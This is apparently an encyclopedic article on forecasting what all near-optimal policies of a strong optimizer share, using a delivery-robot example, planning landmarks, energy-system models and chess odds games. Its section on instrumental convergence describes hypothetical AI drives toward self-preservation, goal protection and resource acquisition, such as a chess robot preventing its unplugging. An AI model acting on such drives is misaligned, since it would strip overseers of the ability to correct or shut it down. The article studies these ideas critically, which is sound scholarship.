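# Predicting what all near-optimal policies share instead of specific actions

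## Why a strong optimizer's actions are hard to predict

An optimizer is anything that steers events towards a goal, such as a chess program, a company, or a person with a plane to catch. It is often hopeless to forecast a very capable optimizer's individual steps, but it can be easy to forecast where they will lead. Forecasters using one method from decision theory and artificial intelligence (AI) safety research therefore look for what all good ways of pursuing the goal have in common, rather than trying to predict most of the individual actions.

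In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose local friend drives them to the airport. The visitor has no idea whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction, but is sure before getting into the car that the drive will end at the airport. The visitor would be just as sure if the friend lived in another district and had to make completely different turns.

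Most forecasts do not work like this. Yudkowsky writes that to predict the planets in detail, one starts from their present positions and runs a model forward. Some simple systems allow a shortcut. If a coin showing heads is turned over once a minute, we can work out that it will show heads again after a hundred minutes without picturing each flip. But the same shortcut also gives the coin's face at every minute in between. The visitor can predict where the drive will end but not each step on the way, and does not need to know where it starts. The visitor does need to be confident that the friend wants them to make the flight, can plan well enough to manage it, and knows the city, but does not need to know any of the streets.

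### The terms

An *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, here the friend. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it might face, including the closed bridge, the traffic jam and the empty road. The *value* of a policy is the average total score it earns by the agent's own goal. Real agents seldom find the best policy, so a forecast has to allow for that. The *slack*, written ε, is how far below the best possible value a policy can fall and still count as near-optimal. The *near-optimal set* contains every policy within the slack.

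A *feature* is any yes-or-no property of a policy or its effects, from a single move to a final result. A *shared feature* is one that every policy in the near-optimal set has. The *predictor* is whoever makes predictions about the agent, and is usually less capable than the agent in the domain.

Suppose the friend scores each drive by the minutes to spare on reaching the terminal, or zero if it never gets there. The motorway leaves 30 minutes, the river road 29, the back streets 28, and a detour with a stop at a bakery 12. With a slack of two minutes, the near-optimal set contains the first three routes but not the detour. The motorway starts with a left turn, the river road with a right turn, and the back streets with neither, so the three routes share no first turn. They all reach the terminal and skip the bakery, and skipping the bakery is a fact about the journey rather than where it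 ends.

### Two reasons why the actions stay hidden

One reason is that the predictor may be less capable than the optimizer. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Someone who could predict Deep Blue's exact move in any position could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Anyone who plays worse must therefore fail to predict some of them. Deep Blue's programmers accepted that they could not predict its every move when they set out to build a player stronger than themselves.

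*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns the same reasoning into a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a system smarter than any person, they could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter. Knowing the system's final goals does not make accurate prediction possible.

The unpredictability result rules out only a predictor who is right every time, and Yampolskiy grants that statistical forecasts can still beat chance. Even a beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one is legal. The argument doesn't imply any particular error rate, so a predictor could miss half the moves or only one in fifty.

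A reader's comment under the Arbital entry objects that anyone with paper and enough time could carry out Deep Blue's program by hand and obtain every move. That is true, but the entry limits its claim to prediction "without machine aid". Someone working through the program is no longer relying on their own chess skill. Person, paper and program together play as well as Deep Blue, but far too slowly to announce a move before the machine plays it. The limit therefore applies to what a predictor can work out with its own resources in the time available. Novelists also get around it by taking more time. The article *Vinge's Law* reports the science-fiction writer Larry Niven's observation that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle on which the author spent months.

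The other reason, which would remain even if the predictor had unlimited skill, is that several actions can be equally good. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to play perfectly, so Vinge's Principle does not apply. All nine opening squares lead to a draw against a perfect opponent, so they are equally good. Someone who has worked through the entire game and knows exactly how much the player values a win, a draw and a loss still cannot tell from this where the first mark will go. The goal determines a set of optimal policies, but which one the agent follows depends on something else about it, such as a habit, the order in which its search lists the options, or a random number. If the agent only has to be near-optimal, nearly tied policies also qualify, and the set grows.

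Sometimes all near-optimal policies share a specific action. In tic-tac-toe, if the first player opens in a corner, the second player must take the centre square to avoid a forced loss. Every optimal policy for the second player therefore includes that reply, and the predictor can name the move in advance. The method leaves unpredicted only the actions on which good policies differ.

The two obstacles have different remedies. More computing power would help a predictor who is too weak to find the good moves, but predicting how an agent will break a tie requires knowing how it works inside. The obstacles also change in opposite ways as the agent gets stronger. According to Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, two very powerful chess engines are more likely to solve a human-solvable problem the same way than two weak engines, whose quirks may lead them to different solutions. A stronger agent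 wastes less, so less slack is needed to cover its behaviour and its goal leaves it fewer options, though exact ties remain however strong it is. Meanwhile, a weak predictor gets worse at seeing what the goal requires.

### Forecasting what the good policies share

The proposal is to predict only the features that all near-optimal policies share. If the agent's policy is near-optimal and every near-optimal policy has a given feature, then the agent's policy has it, whichever policy it is. This inference is trivial, so all the difficulty is in establishing the two premises.

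The airport visitor's knowledge of what the friend wants, and how competently the friend can get it, supports the first premise. The second premise is about the goal and the world, so a predictor can examine it without looking inside the agent. Vinge's Principle also limits this examination, because a predictor who can't foresee the agent's action may also fail to think of a good policy that lacks the feature. For example, if every route the visitor has heard of crosses the river by a bridge, the visitor may wrongly conclude that all good routes do, when there is also a tunnel. Arrival at the airport avoids this problem because it is part of the goal, since a passenger can't board the plane without getting to the airport. Features less closely tied to the goal need an argument that covers policies nobody has thought of.

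Grouping plans by how good they are is an older idea than the vocabulary used here. *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes measuring an optimizer's power by counting the outcomes at least as good, by the optimizer's own preferences, as the one it achieved, and dividing by the number of possible outcomes. A share of one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits of power, because 2 to the power of 20 is roughly a million. When outcomes are uncertain, the count covers plans with equal or greater expected value. The set being counted resembles the near-optimal set, except that its threshold is the result achieved instead of a value just below the best possible. The measure gives only the size of this set, while a predictor wants to know what the outcomes in it have in common.

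The same post suggests treating a process as optimizing when its behaviour is easier to predict from its goals than from its internal state and exact actions. In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that without a narrow enough prior on possible preferences, almost any behaviour counts as optimizing something. Yudkowsky replied that attributing a preference is justified if it makes some outcomes more surprising than others before they happen. This seriously constrains predictions about what near-optimal policies share, because someone who adjusts the goal after each observation can always find a set of "near-optimal" policies that includes what the agent just did, without having predicted anything.

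### One known goal, or most goals

So far the predictor has known the agent's goal. A predictor who doesn't know it can try asking what would be useful for most goals an agent might have. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of four superintelligent agents: one wants paperclips, one wants diamonds, one wants to keep a button pressed for as long as possible, and one wants sapient beings to have fun. Their best policies differ, but the article argues that all four would include moving matter and energy efficiently, perhaps through superconducting cables. It calls a strategy convergent if the best policies for most compactly describable goals are likely to include that strategy.

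Neither kind of forecast implies the other, though people often confuse them. Arrival at the airport is a shared feature for the friend's goal but useless for nearly every other goal. Conversely, suppose that stocking extra fuel raises the best achievable value by one per cent for ninety out of a hundred possible goals. The best policy for each of those ninety goals includes the fuel, which makes it convergent by Arbital's definition. But if policies within two per cent of the best count as near-optimal, each of the ninety goals also has a near-optimal policy that skips the fuel, so the fuel is a shared feature for none of them.

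Unlike the airport forecast, a forecast about most goals also assumes some way of weighting goals, and the agent in question may be one of the exceptions. But the predictor can make the forecast without knowing the agent's goal. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* gives a rule of thumb for finding candidate strategies, which is that if a paperclip maximizer would want something that has nothing in particular to do with paperclips, many other goals probably call for it too. The article adds that a strategy does not count as convergent if some other strategy would yield even more paperclips.

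### Where the ideas come from

The idea that a strong optimizer's actions are hard to predict comes from fiction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected the story with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Yudkowsky later condensed this into Vinge's Law, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. Vinge's Principle is the nonfictional form. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) extended the difficulty to history. Vinge argued that people would have to discard their existing models once technology produced greater-than-human intelligence, and that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

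The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought the future after superintelligence would be more predictable than Vinge claimed. In a reply to Vinge, quoted by Yampolskiy, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a sphere at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also expected economic rationality to make the behavior of competing agents partly predictable. In posts from 2008, Yudkowsky made the general point that one can justifiably know the consequence of an optimizer's actions without knowing the actions themselves.

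In the same year, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro supplied a version that applies when a system's goals are unknown. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". These include improving themselves, protecting themselves and their goals, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) makes the case with a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot can't play if it is unplugged, so by its own standard it has strong reason to prevent that. Resources such as space, time, matter and free energy also help with almost any goal, including playing chess.

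Omohundro expected a system to normally protect its goals from change, but he allowed exceptions. The system might delete part of its goals if that part took a lot of resources to store and was unlikely to matter. It might also adopt a preference for retaliation and reveal it to its rivals, because a credible threat deters them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its standard name and wording. According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, attaining any of several things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These are convergent instrumental goals, useful as means to final goals, which an agent values for their own sake. Bostrom's candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology,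 and resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. For example, people in modern societies have no drive to file tax returns, though doing so is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for them.

Bostrom described the thesis as one of three ways to predict a system's behavior. If the designers succeed in giving a system a particular goal, one can predict that it will pursue that goal. If engineers copy a human mind into software, the copy may inherit the human's motives. A predictor who knows almost nothing about the final goal can still rely on convergent reasons. Bostrom thought this works better the more intelligent the agent is, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize what would serve its goal. He wrote that one can predict that the agent will pursue the convergent goals, but "not the specific actions" by which it will pursue them.

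Bostrom's wording is weak where it moves from "would raise the chances of success" to "likely to be pursued". An action can raise an agent's chances and still not be worth the resources it takes, or be worse than an alternative. Bostrom concedes several such cases. For example, an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence, and an agent that can't gather resources efficiently may do better to leave them alone. Researchers still dispute how much of the thesis holds given these concessions, especially for power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal but suspects that the claim may be of limited use for prediction. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences establishes the thesis in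 a form strong enough to show that AI agents would disempower humanity.

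## When every near-optimal policy shares a feature

We can test whether all near-optimal policies share a feature by forbidding the feature and measuring how much value the best remaining policy loses. If the loss is larger than the slack allowed for near-optimal policies, every near-optimal policy has the feature.

### The test

Let B be the best possible value, and let W be the best value of any policy that lacks the feature. The difference, c = B − W, is the *cost of doing without* the feature (a plain label, not an established term). The feature is shared at slack ε exactly when ε is smaller than c. The proof takes two lines:

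- If ε < c, any policy that lacks the feature is worth at most B − c, which is less than B − ε, so it is not near-optimal.
- If ε ≥ c, the best policy that lacks the feature is worth B − c, which is at least B − ε, so it is near-optimal and the feature is not shared.

The second line assumes that there is a best policy among those lacking the feature, which is always true if there are finitely many such policies. If no policy lacks the feature, c is infinite and the feature is shared at every slack. If some optimal policy lacks it, c is zero and the feature is never shared. When ε equals c, the answer depends on whether a near-optimal policy may fall short by exactly ε. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) requires the shortfall to be strictly less than ε, so the feature is still shared in that case.

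### The delivery robot

A robot has to take a parcel to a customer on the far side of a frozen lake. It can charge its battery first or leave with the charge it has, then take the north road, the south road, or a short cut over the ice. It can also stay at home. The values are average scores that already allow for delays, flat batteries and broken ice.

| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Charge, then north road | 96 |
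| Charge, then south road | 95 |
| Charge, then ice | 88 |
| No charge, north road | 66 |
| No charge, south road | 65 |
| No charge, ice | 60 |
| Stay home | 0 |

The robot's best policy is to charge and take the north road, which earns 96 points. If it can't use the north road, it can charge and take the south road for 95, a loss of 1. If it can't use either road, the best it can do is charge and cross the ice for 88, a loss of 8. If it can't charge, it can take the north road for 66, a loss of 30. If it can't set out at all, it earns nothing, a loss of 96.

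| Feature | Cost of doing without | Slack 0.5 | Slack 5 | Slack 10 | Slack 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the north road | 1 | shared | no | no | no |
| Takes one of the two roads | 8 | shared | shared | no | no |
| Charges first | 30 | shared | shared | shared | no |
| Sets out | 96 | shared | shared | shared | shared |
| *Number of near-optimal policies* | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

So someone who knows only that the robot's policy is within 5 points of the best can predict that the robot will charge and then take a road, but not which road.

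The 30 points for charging are the most that the robot would give up to charge, beyond the electricity and the time spent at the socket, which the values already include. If charging carried an extra penalty of 29 points, charging and taking the north road would still be best, with 67 points against 66 without charging, but with a penalty of 31 points it would no longer be best.

Operations researchers have studied such tolls under the name "tolerances". *Some Basics on Tolerances* (Molitor, Jäger and Goldengorin, 2005) considers problems such as finding the cheapest route through a network, where a solution is a set of elements, each with a cost. The "upper tolerance" of an element in an optimal solution is the most that its cost can rise before that solution stops being optimal. The paper shows that when the total cost is the sum of the elements' costs, the upper tolerance equals the cost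 of the best solution without the element minus the optimal cost, which is the toll for doing without it. It also shows that an element belongs to every optimal solution exactly when its upper tolerance is above zero, which is the test at zero slack. Finding a tolerance takes two runs of the optimizer, one as normal and one with the element ruled out. A predictor with a good enough model could find the robot's tolls the same way.

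However, a feature's tolerance can differ from what the agent loses by doing without it. A toll on the ice could rise indefinitely without changing the robot's best policy, because that policy doesn't use the ice. Jäger and Turkensteen (2024), in *Extending the definition of single and set tolerances*, therefore give an infinite upper tolerance to any element that appears in no optimal solution. But the robot loses nothing by doing without the ice. They also give an example in which a solution's cost is the cost of its most expensive element. The solutions are {w, y}, {x, y} and {z}, and the elements w, x, y and z cost 2, 3, 7 and 8. The first two solutions tie at 7. The cost of w can rise from 2 to 7 without making {w, y} any worse, so w has a tolerance of 5, yet {x, y} does just as well without w. A predictor should therefore look at what the agent loses without the feature, rather than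 at the feature's tolerance.

### More slack leaves fewer shared features

As the slack grows, the near-optimal set gains policies and never loses any, as Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. Each new policy may lack a feature that all the others had, so more slack can reduce the number of shared features but never increase it. Turner also proves that if rewards are bounded, a large enough slack makes every policy near-optimal. For the robot, this happens at slack 96, when even staying at home counts as near-optimal and a predictor can't forecast anything about what the robot will do.

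Slack is an allowance for the agent's mistakes, so the predictor has to base it on how large those mistakes might be, not on which value gives the most interesting forecast. At slack 0.5, the table gives a complete description of the robot's trip. If the robot is only within 5 points of the best, that description may be wrong, but the forecasts that it will charge and take a road still hold.

"North or south" is shared at slack 5, although neither road is shared on its own. The loss from doing without the north road is 1, and the loss from doing without the south road is 0, because each can replace the other. A policy has to use the ice only if it gives up both roads. The loss from doing without "A or B" is always at least as large as the loss from doing without either one alone, and it can be much larger when A and B are good substitutes.

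If one feature guarantees another, a policy loses at least as much by lacking the second as by lacking the first. Taking the north road guarantees taking a road, which guarantees setting out, and the losses from lacking these features are 1, 8 and 96 respectively. Coarse features therefore stay common to all near-optimal policies under more slack than fine ones do, but they give the predictor less information.

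A policy can lack the combination "A and B" by lacking either part, so the loss from doing without the combination is the smaller of the losses from doing without each part. For "charges and takes a road", that loss is 8. All near-optimal policies share the combination whenever they all share both parts. A predictor can therefore join any number of shared features into one forecast without making it less reliable, whereas adding details to a probabilistic forecast usually makes it less likely to be right.

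Dubois and Ernst (2021) apply this method to a much larger problem in *Computing Necessary Conditions for Near-Optimality in Capacity Expansion Planning Problems*. Their model finds the cheapest European power system for 2050 that meets demand with CO2 emissions 99% below 1990 levels. They measure slack as a percentage of that lowest cost, and they call a condition that holds for every solution within the slack a "necessary condition" for near-optimality. They fix the slack and find the smallest amount of each technology that any plan within it includes, whereas the robot example fixes a feature and finds the slack at which that feature stops being shared.

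An optimal policy can rely heavily on something that could be replaced at little extra cost. The cheapest plan includes 249 gigawatts of lithium-ion batteries, so a forecast based on it would have predicted batteries all over Europe. But if the system is allowed to cost up to 5% more, it can do without them.

Their results for wind and solar power follow the same pattern as the robot's roads. The cheapest plan has 862 gigawatts of onshore wind, offshore wind and solar panels. As the slack rises towards 20%, the required amounts of onshore wind and of solar each fall to zero, but the required total for all three stays above 600 gigawatts. Beyond 2.5% slack, no individual power line needs expanding, but the network still needs substantial new capacity at 20%. In *Multi-objective near-optimal necessary conditions for multi-sectoral planning*, Dubois, Dumas and colleagues (2023) similarly found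 that Belgium depends heavily on imported energy, though no single resource is essential. These conclusions hold only for the prices and constraints in the models, and Dubois and Ernst warn that other parameters could give different necessary conditions.

Many of the necessary conditions are redundant. If every plan needs at least 600 gigawatts of renewables, then every plan also needs at least 500. Dubois and Ernst therefore look for the conditions that no other necessary condition implies. Similarly, someone forecasting the robot at slack 5 can leave out "sets out", because "takes a road" implies it.

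Researchers in AI planning usually judge a plan only by whether it reaches the goal. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, define a landmark as a fact that is true at some point in every valid plan. If success scores 1, failure scores 0 and at least one plan succeeds, then for any slack below 1 the near-optimal plans are exactly the successful ones, and the landmarks are features they share. Planners also use landmarks of the "north or south" kind, which *The LAMA Planner* (2014) describes as "disjunctive landmarks", sets of facts of which at least one must be true at some point in every plan.

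The two definitions give different results when the goal is impossible. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that every fact is then trivially a landmark, since no valid plan exists to serve as a counterexample. Under the scoring rule, every plan is worth 0 and is therefore optimal, so the only shared features are those that every possible plan has.

### Points or percentages

To interpret a slack of 5, the predictor needs to know the scale of the rewards. Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Multiplying the robot's scores by ten also multiplies the points lost by doing without a feature, so the same forecasts hold as long as the slack is multiplied by ten too.

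If the slack is a percentage, adding a constant to every policy's value can change which features are shared. One per cent of the best value, 96, is 0.96, which is less than 1, so the north road is shared. If the robot received 100 extra points whatever it did, one per cent of the best value would be 1.96 and the north road would no longer be shared, although the robot faces the same choice as before. A percentage makes sense for a power system, whose cost has a natural zero, but an absolute slack is safer for goals without one.

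### Agents that randomize

So far the robot has followed one policy from the list. An agent may instead choose between policies at random, in which case its value is the average of their values. Such an agent can be near-optimal overall even if it sometimes follows a policy that is far from optimal.

Let q be the probability that the agent follows a policy lacking the feature. Those policies are worth at most B − c and the others at most B, so the agent's average value is at most B − qc. If that average is within ε of B, then qc is at most ε, and therefore

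q ≤ ε / c.

The probability of lacking a feature is at most the slack divided by the loss from doing without it. At slack 5, the robot may cross the ice with probability up to 5/8 (0.625), skip charging with probability up to 5/30 (about 0.167), and stay at home with probability up to 5/96 (about 0.05). For the north road, the formula gives an upper bound of 5, which is no restriction because a probability can't exceed 1.

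The robot can reach each of these limits, but only one at a time, because its total average loss has to stay within 5. If it always charges, then crosses the ice with probability 0.625 and takes the north road otherwise, its average is 0.625 × 88 + 0.375 × 96 = 91, exactly 5 below the best. That uses the whole allowed loss, so the robot can't also skip charging now and then.

The table lists "takes one of the two roads" as shared at slack 5, but a randomizing robot within that slack may be more likely to cross the ice than to take a road. Any positive slack lets a randomizing agent sometimes omit a feature, provided the loss from omitting it is finite. For example, a robot that skips charging once in a million trips still has a value of almost 96. If randomized rules count as policies, an agent can violate "always charges" with an arbitrarily small loss, so the yes-or-no test can't certify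 that feature at any slack. The bound still makes charging a good forecast, because the loss from skipping it is large compared with the slack. The same reasoning, an instance of Markov's inequality, also limits how often a near-optimal agent can make mistakes that lose a lot of value.

Some agents randomize at every step instead of choosing a whole policy at the outset. This is harmless for optimal policies in at least one broad class of problems. *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes* proves that an agent can follow a different optimal policy at each step and still earn the best average reward, provided that every state can be reached from every other under any policy. Switching between near-optimal policies, however, can lose more than following either one. Suppose one policy loses 4 points by a bad turn at the first junction and another loses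 4 by a bad turn at the second. Both are within a slack of 5, but an agent that switches between them may take both bad turns and lose 8. The bound still applies to an agent that mixes policies this way, but the predictor has to show that the mixture itself is near-optimal, not just the policies in it.

### Near-optimal from the start or in every situation

Because its value is an average, a policy can be near-optimal from the start and still contain terrible instructions for rare situations.

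Suppose that on one trip in a hundred a fallen tree blocks the north road. Turning back and taking the south road is then worth 80 points, and waiting until the battery runs out is worth nothing. The value of 96 assumes that the robot turns back. An otherwise identical robot that waits loses 80 points on one trip in a hundred, or 0.8 on average, so its policy is worth 95.2. This is better than charging and taking the south road, and well within a slack of 5. A predictor who relied on the robot's near-optimality to forecast that it would turn back could be badly wrong.

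In general, suppose that a policy reaches some situation with probability p and then does L points worse than the best continuation. Switching to the best continuation there would raise the policy's value from the start by pL. The improved policy can't be worth more than B, so the original must fall short of B by at least pL. If the original is near-optimal, L is therefore at most ε/p, which means the agent can behave worse in rarer situations. If trees blocked the road on one trip in ten, waiting would lose 8 points on average, so no policy within a slack of 5 could wait.

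Perfect optimality removes part of the problem. Leike observes that a policy with the best possible value at the start acts optimally in every situation it can reach, whereas a policy within ε of the best at the start may not be within ε later. But Grand-Clément explains that a policy that is optimal from a given start "need not take 'good actions'" in states it doesn't visit. If the robot always takes the north road, its instructions for a flood on the south road can be absurd without lowering its value.

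Delay can hide losses in the same way as low probability if the agent discounts the future, giving later rewards less weight. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, describe a single player who chooses in each period whether to continue or stop. Stopping ends the game with a loss of 1, and continuing forever loses nothing. If each period counts for 90% as much as the one before, a plan to stop in period 50 loses only about 0.005 as judged from the start. Judged in period 50, stopping loses the full 1.

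This can change the forecast for what the agents do from the first move. Mailath and colleagues also consider a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat a known number of times. In each round both get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with −1. If each cooperates for as long as the other does, a sufficiently patient player can gain only by defecting in the last round, which adds 1. In a long enough game, discounting makes that gain smaller than the slack when measured from the start, so cooperating throughout is near-optimal for each player given what the other does. If each choice must instead be within the slack when the player makes it, then for any slack below 1 both players must defect in the last round. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies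 to every earlier round, so they must defect in all of them.

Many definitions of near-optimality use the stricter standard. Turner describes the traditional one as requiring a policy to be within ε of the best from every state, and Leike requires this after every possible history. Every policy that meets the stricter standard is also near-optimal from the start, so it has any feature that all policies near-optimal from the start share. The stricter standard can add further shared features, such as turning back at the fallen tree. But a predictor needs more evidence to rely on the stricter standard, because a long record of good average scores supports near-optimality from the start but is only weak evidence of near-optimality in a situation that came up once or never.

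## Predicting the final outcome

The final result is often the easiest shared feature to find, because the agent's goal already describes it. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a chess game between Garry Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. To guess the next move, he would look for the best one he could find, so his guess in a given position would be the same whichever player was moving. But he believes that Kasparov is better, so he predicts that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. If Kasparov drew or lost, that would be evidence against this belief.

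The moves of a chess game fully determine its result, so it seems odd at first that the forecasts of the result can differ when the forecasts of the moves are the same for both players.

### The same moves but a different result

Suppose a spectator watches Deep Blue play and gives a probability for each legal move at every turn. These probabilities can be well calibrated even if the spectator knows nothing about strategy. If there are 20 legal moves, for example, the spectator can give each 5%. Now replace Deep Blue with RandomBlue, a program that draws each move at random from the spectator's own forecast of what Deep Blue would do. In any position, the spectator makes the same forecast for both programs' next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

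A simpler game shows where the difference comes from. A player has to pass through ten rooms, each with a left door and a right door. One door is safe and the other ends the game. A strong player can work out the rule that determines which doors are safe, but the spectator can't. The spectator therefore gives each door a 50% chance of being the strong player's choice, and each sequence of ten doors a 1 in 1,024 chance. The spectator would make the same forecast of the doors chosen by a player who tosses a coin in every room. But the strong player always gets through, while the coin-tosser gets through once in 1,024 games on average. The spectator can predict this because they know the strong player will choose the safe doors, even though they don't know which doors those are.

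Beliefs about the result therefore depend both on beliefs about the moves and on how the moves relate to facts that the spectator hasn't worked out. With unlimited computing power, the spectator would know the safe doors and could predict the strong player's choices, so the puzzle would disappear. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a similar explanation in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The rules of chess determine a vast structure of possible games, and a stronger player knows more truths about that structure, so a surprising move by a stronger player is evidence about it. If Deep Blue makes a move that looks bad, the spectator should suspect that the move is better than it looks. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably a blunder.

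### The pinball objection

An outcome can be predictable without an optimizer. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that everybody knows a pinball will end up in the hole, even though nobody can calculate its path off the bumpers, and asked, "Is gravity really such a genius?" Similarly, an atom with a half-life of one minute may decay at any moment, but its chance of surviving an hour is 1 in 2^60, or about one in a billion billion.

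We can distinguish these cases from chess by asking what a random imitation would do. If a machine drew each bounce at random from the right probabilities, its ball would fall into the hole as reliably as a real one. One reply to the objection was that the probabilities of the individual bounces are enough to prove that the ball reaches the bottom, but predicting Kasparov's result also requires knowing that he is trying to win.

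Obstacles also affect the two kinds of forecast differently. The ball stops against whatever blocks the hole, but the friend driving to the airport takes the river road if the motorway is closed, even if that means driving away from the airport at first. Another reply made the same point about water, which doesn't flow uphill a little to flow downhill a lot later.

A third commenter thought this wasn't strange, because the same is true of thermostats. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, we can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The temperature is predictable because the thermostat switches the heating on and off to produce it. If the heating came on just as often but at random times, the temperature would drift. So to forecast a result from a goal, we need the agent to be able to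 correct for whatever happens, but it doesn't have to be intelligent. The goal also has to be achievable, because in a cold enough winter the heating may run all day and the room may still only reach 15°C.

### A lower bound on the result

A predictor can allow for this limit without knowing the best achievable value, B. Suppose the predictor can see one plan that the agent could follow, worth v by the agent's own goal. The best plan is worth at least as much, so B ≥ v. A near-optimal agent's policy is worth at least B − ε, where ε is the slack, and therefore

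value of the agent's policy ≥ B − ε ≥ v − ε.

For example, the airport visitor may know only the bus route, which would leave 15 minutes to spare if the friend drove it. With a slack of two minutes, the visitor can predict that they will arrive with at least 13 minutes to spare on average. This forecast is correct but too cautious, because the friend's good routes leave 28 to 30 minutes. The friend doesn't have to take the bus route or even know about it. The argument gives no upper bound, because a stronger agent may find plans that the predictor can't imagine.

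The bound predicts victory only if v is high. Against a perfect tic-tac-toe opponent, for example, it guarantees only a draw. In chess, a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. If a predictor sees how the agent can force a draw and allows a slack of 0.05, they can forecast an average score of at least 0.45, which the agent could achieve without ever winning. If they see a plan worth 0.98 and allow a slack of 0.02, they can forecast an average of at least 0.96. The agent then loses at most 4 games in 100, or draws at most 8 if it never loses.

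Yudkowsky can't see a plan that would beat Mr. G, so his confidence has to come from Kasparov's record. If Kasparov has scored 80% against similar players, he evidently has some policy with an expected score of about 0.8 against them. Yudkowsky then only needs to assume that Kasparov will keep playing as well as before against the same kind of opponent.

### Elo ratings and odds games

The Elo rating system turns records like this into forecasts. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score is

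E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

This gives an expected score of 0.5 for equal players, about 0.76 for a rating gap of 200 points, 0.91 for 400 and 0.99 for 800. A score of 0.99 could mean 99 wins and one loss in 100 games, or 98 wins and two draws. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, has a rating of about 3700, roughly 800 points above the highest rating any human has reached. This comparison is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly by playing each other.

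Odds games, in which the stronger side starts without some of its pieces, test the gap more directly. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built around a neural network. Its developers' *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports two matches in which Leela started without a knight. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat Leela, winning six games, losing two and drawing two. The developers then trained a network specially for odds games. In December it beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, winning six games, losing one and drawing seven.

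Since then, even the best human players have lost fast games at these odds. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who tunes the odds bots, reported in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) that Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, had lost to Leela 8.5 to 0.5 at knight odds. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds per move. Kaufman also reported, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, that Hikaru Nakamura lost blitz matches 14 to 2 at knight odds and 9.5 to 4.5 at rook odds.

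In a later challenge, Leela gave up its queen for only a knight. Titled players could win a prize by scoring more than half the points in 30 consecutive blitz games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slowest time limit allowed, three minutes plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, finished ahead, by 20 to 14.

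People do much better against Leela with more time. Joel Benjamin, a former US champion rated far below Caruana, beat Leela at knight odds with an hour per game, winning two games, losing one and drawing five. In November 2025, players in Jerusalem had 90 minutes each against Leela, which mostly played without a rook and at blitz speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 18 wins, 8 draws and 5 losses for Leela in the 31 games at rook odds. By the Elo formula, that 71% score corresponds to a rating about 155 points above the opponents' average of 2166. In blitz games at the same odds, Leela performed at about 2909 against top grandmasters.

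So even with a huge gap in skill, a predictor has to know the starting position and the time limit to say who will win. A perfect opponent would beat Leela from most of these starting positions, so the lower bound, the best value Leela could achieve against such an opponent, is close to zero. Leela wins because real opponents make mistakes, and they make more of them when they have less time. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where choosing at random with equal probabilities is unexploitable. But against someone who always plays rock, random play only breaks even, while paper wins every time. Leela's odds play is similarly meant to exploit fallible opponents, so a predictor has to estimate how fallible they are to know what Leela can achieve.

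### How much actions vary when results don't

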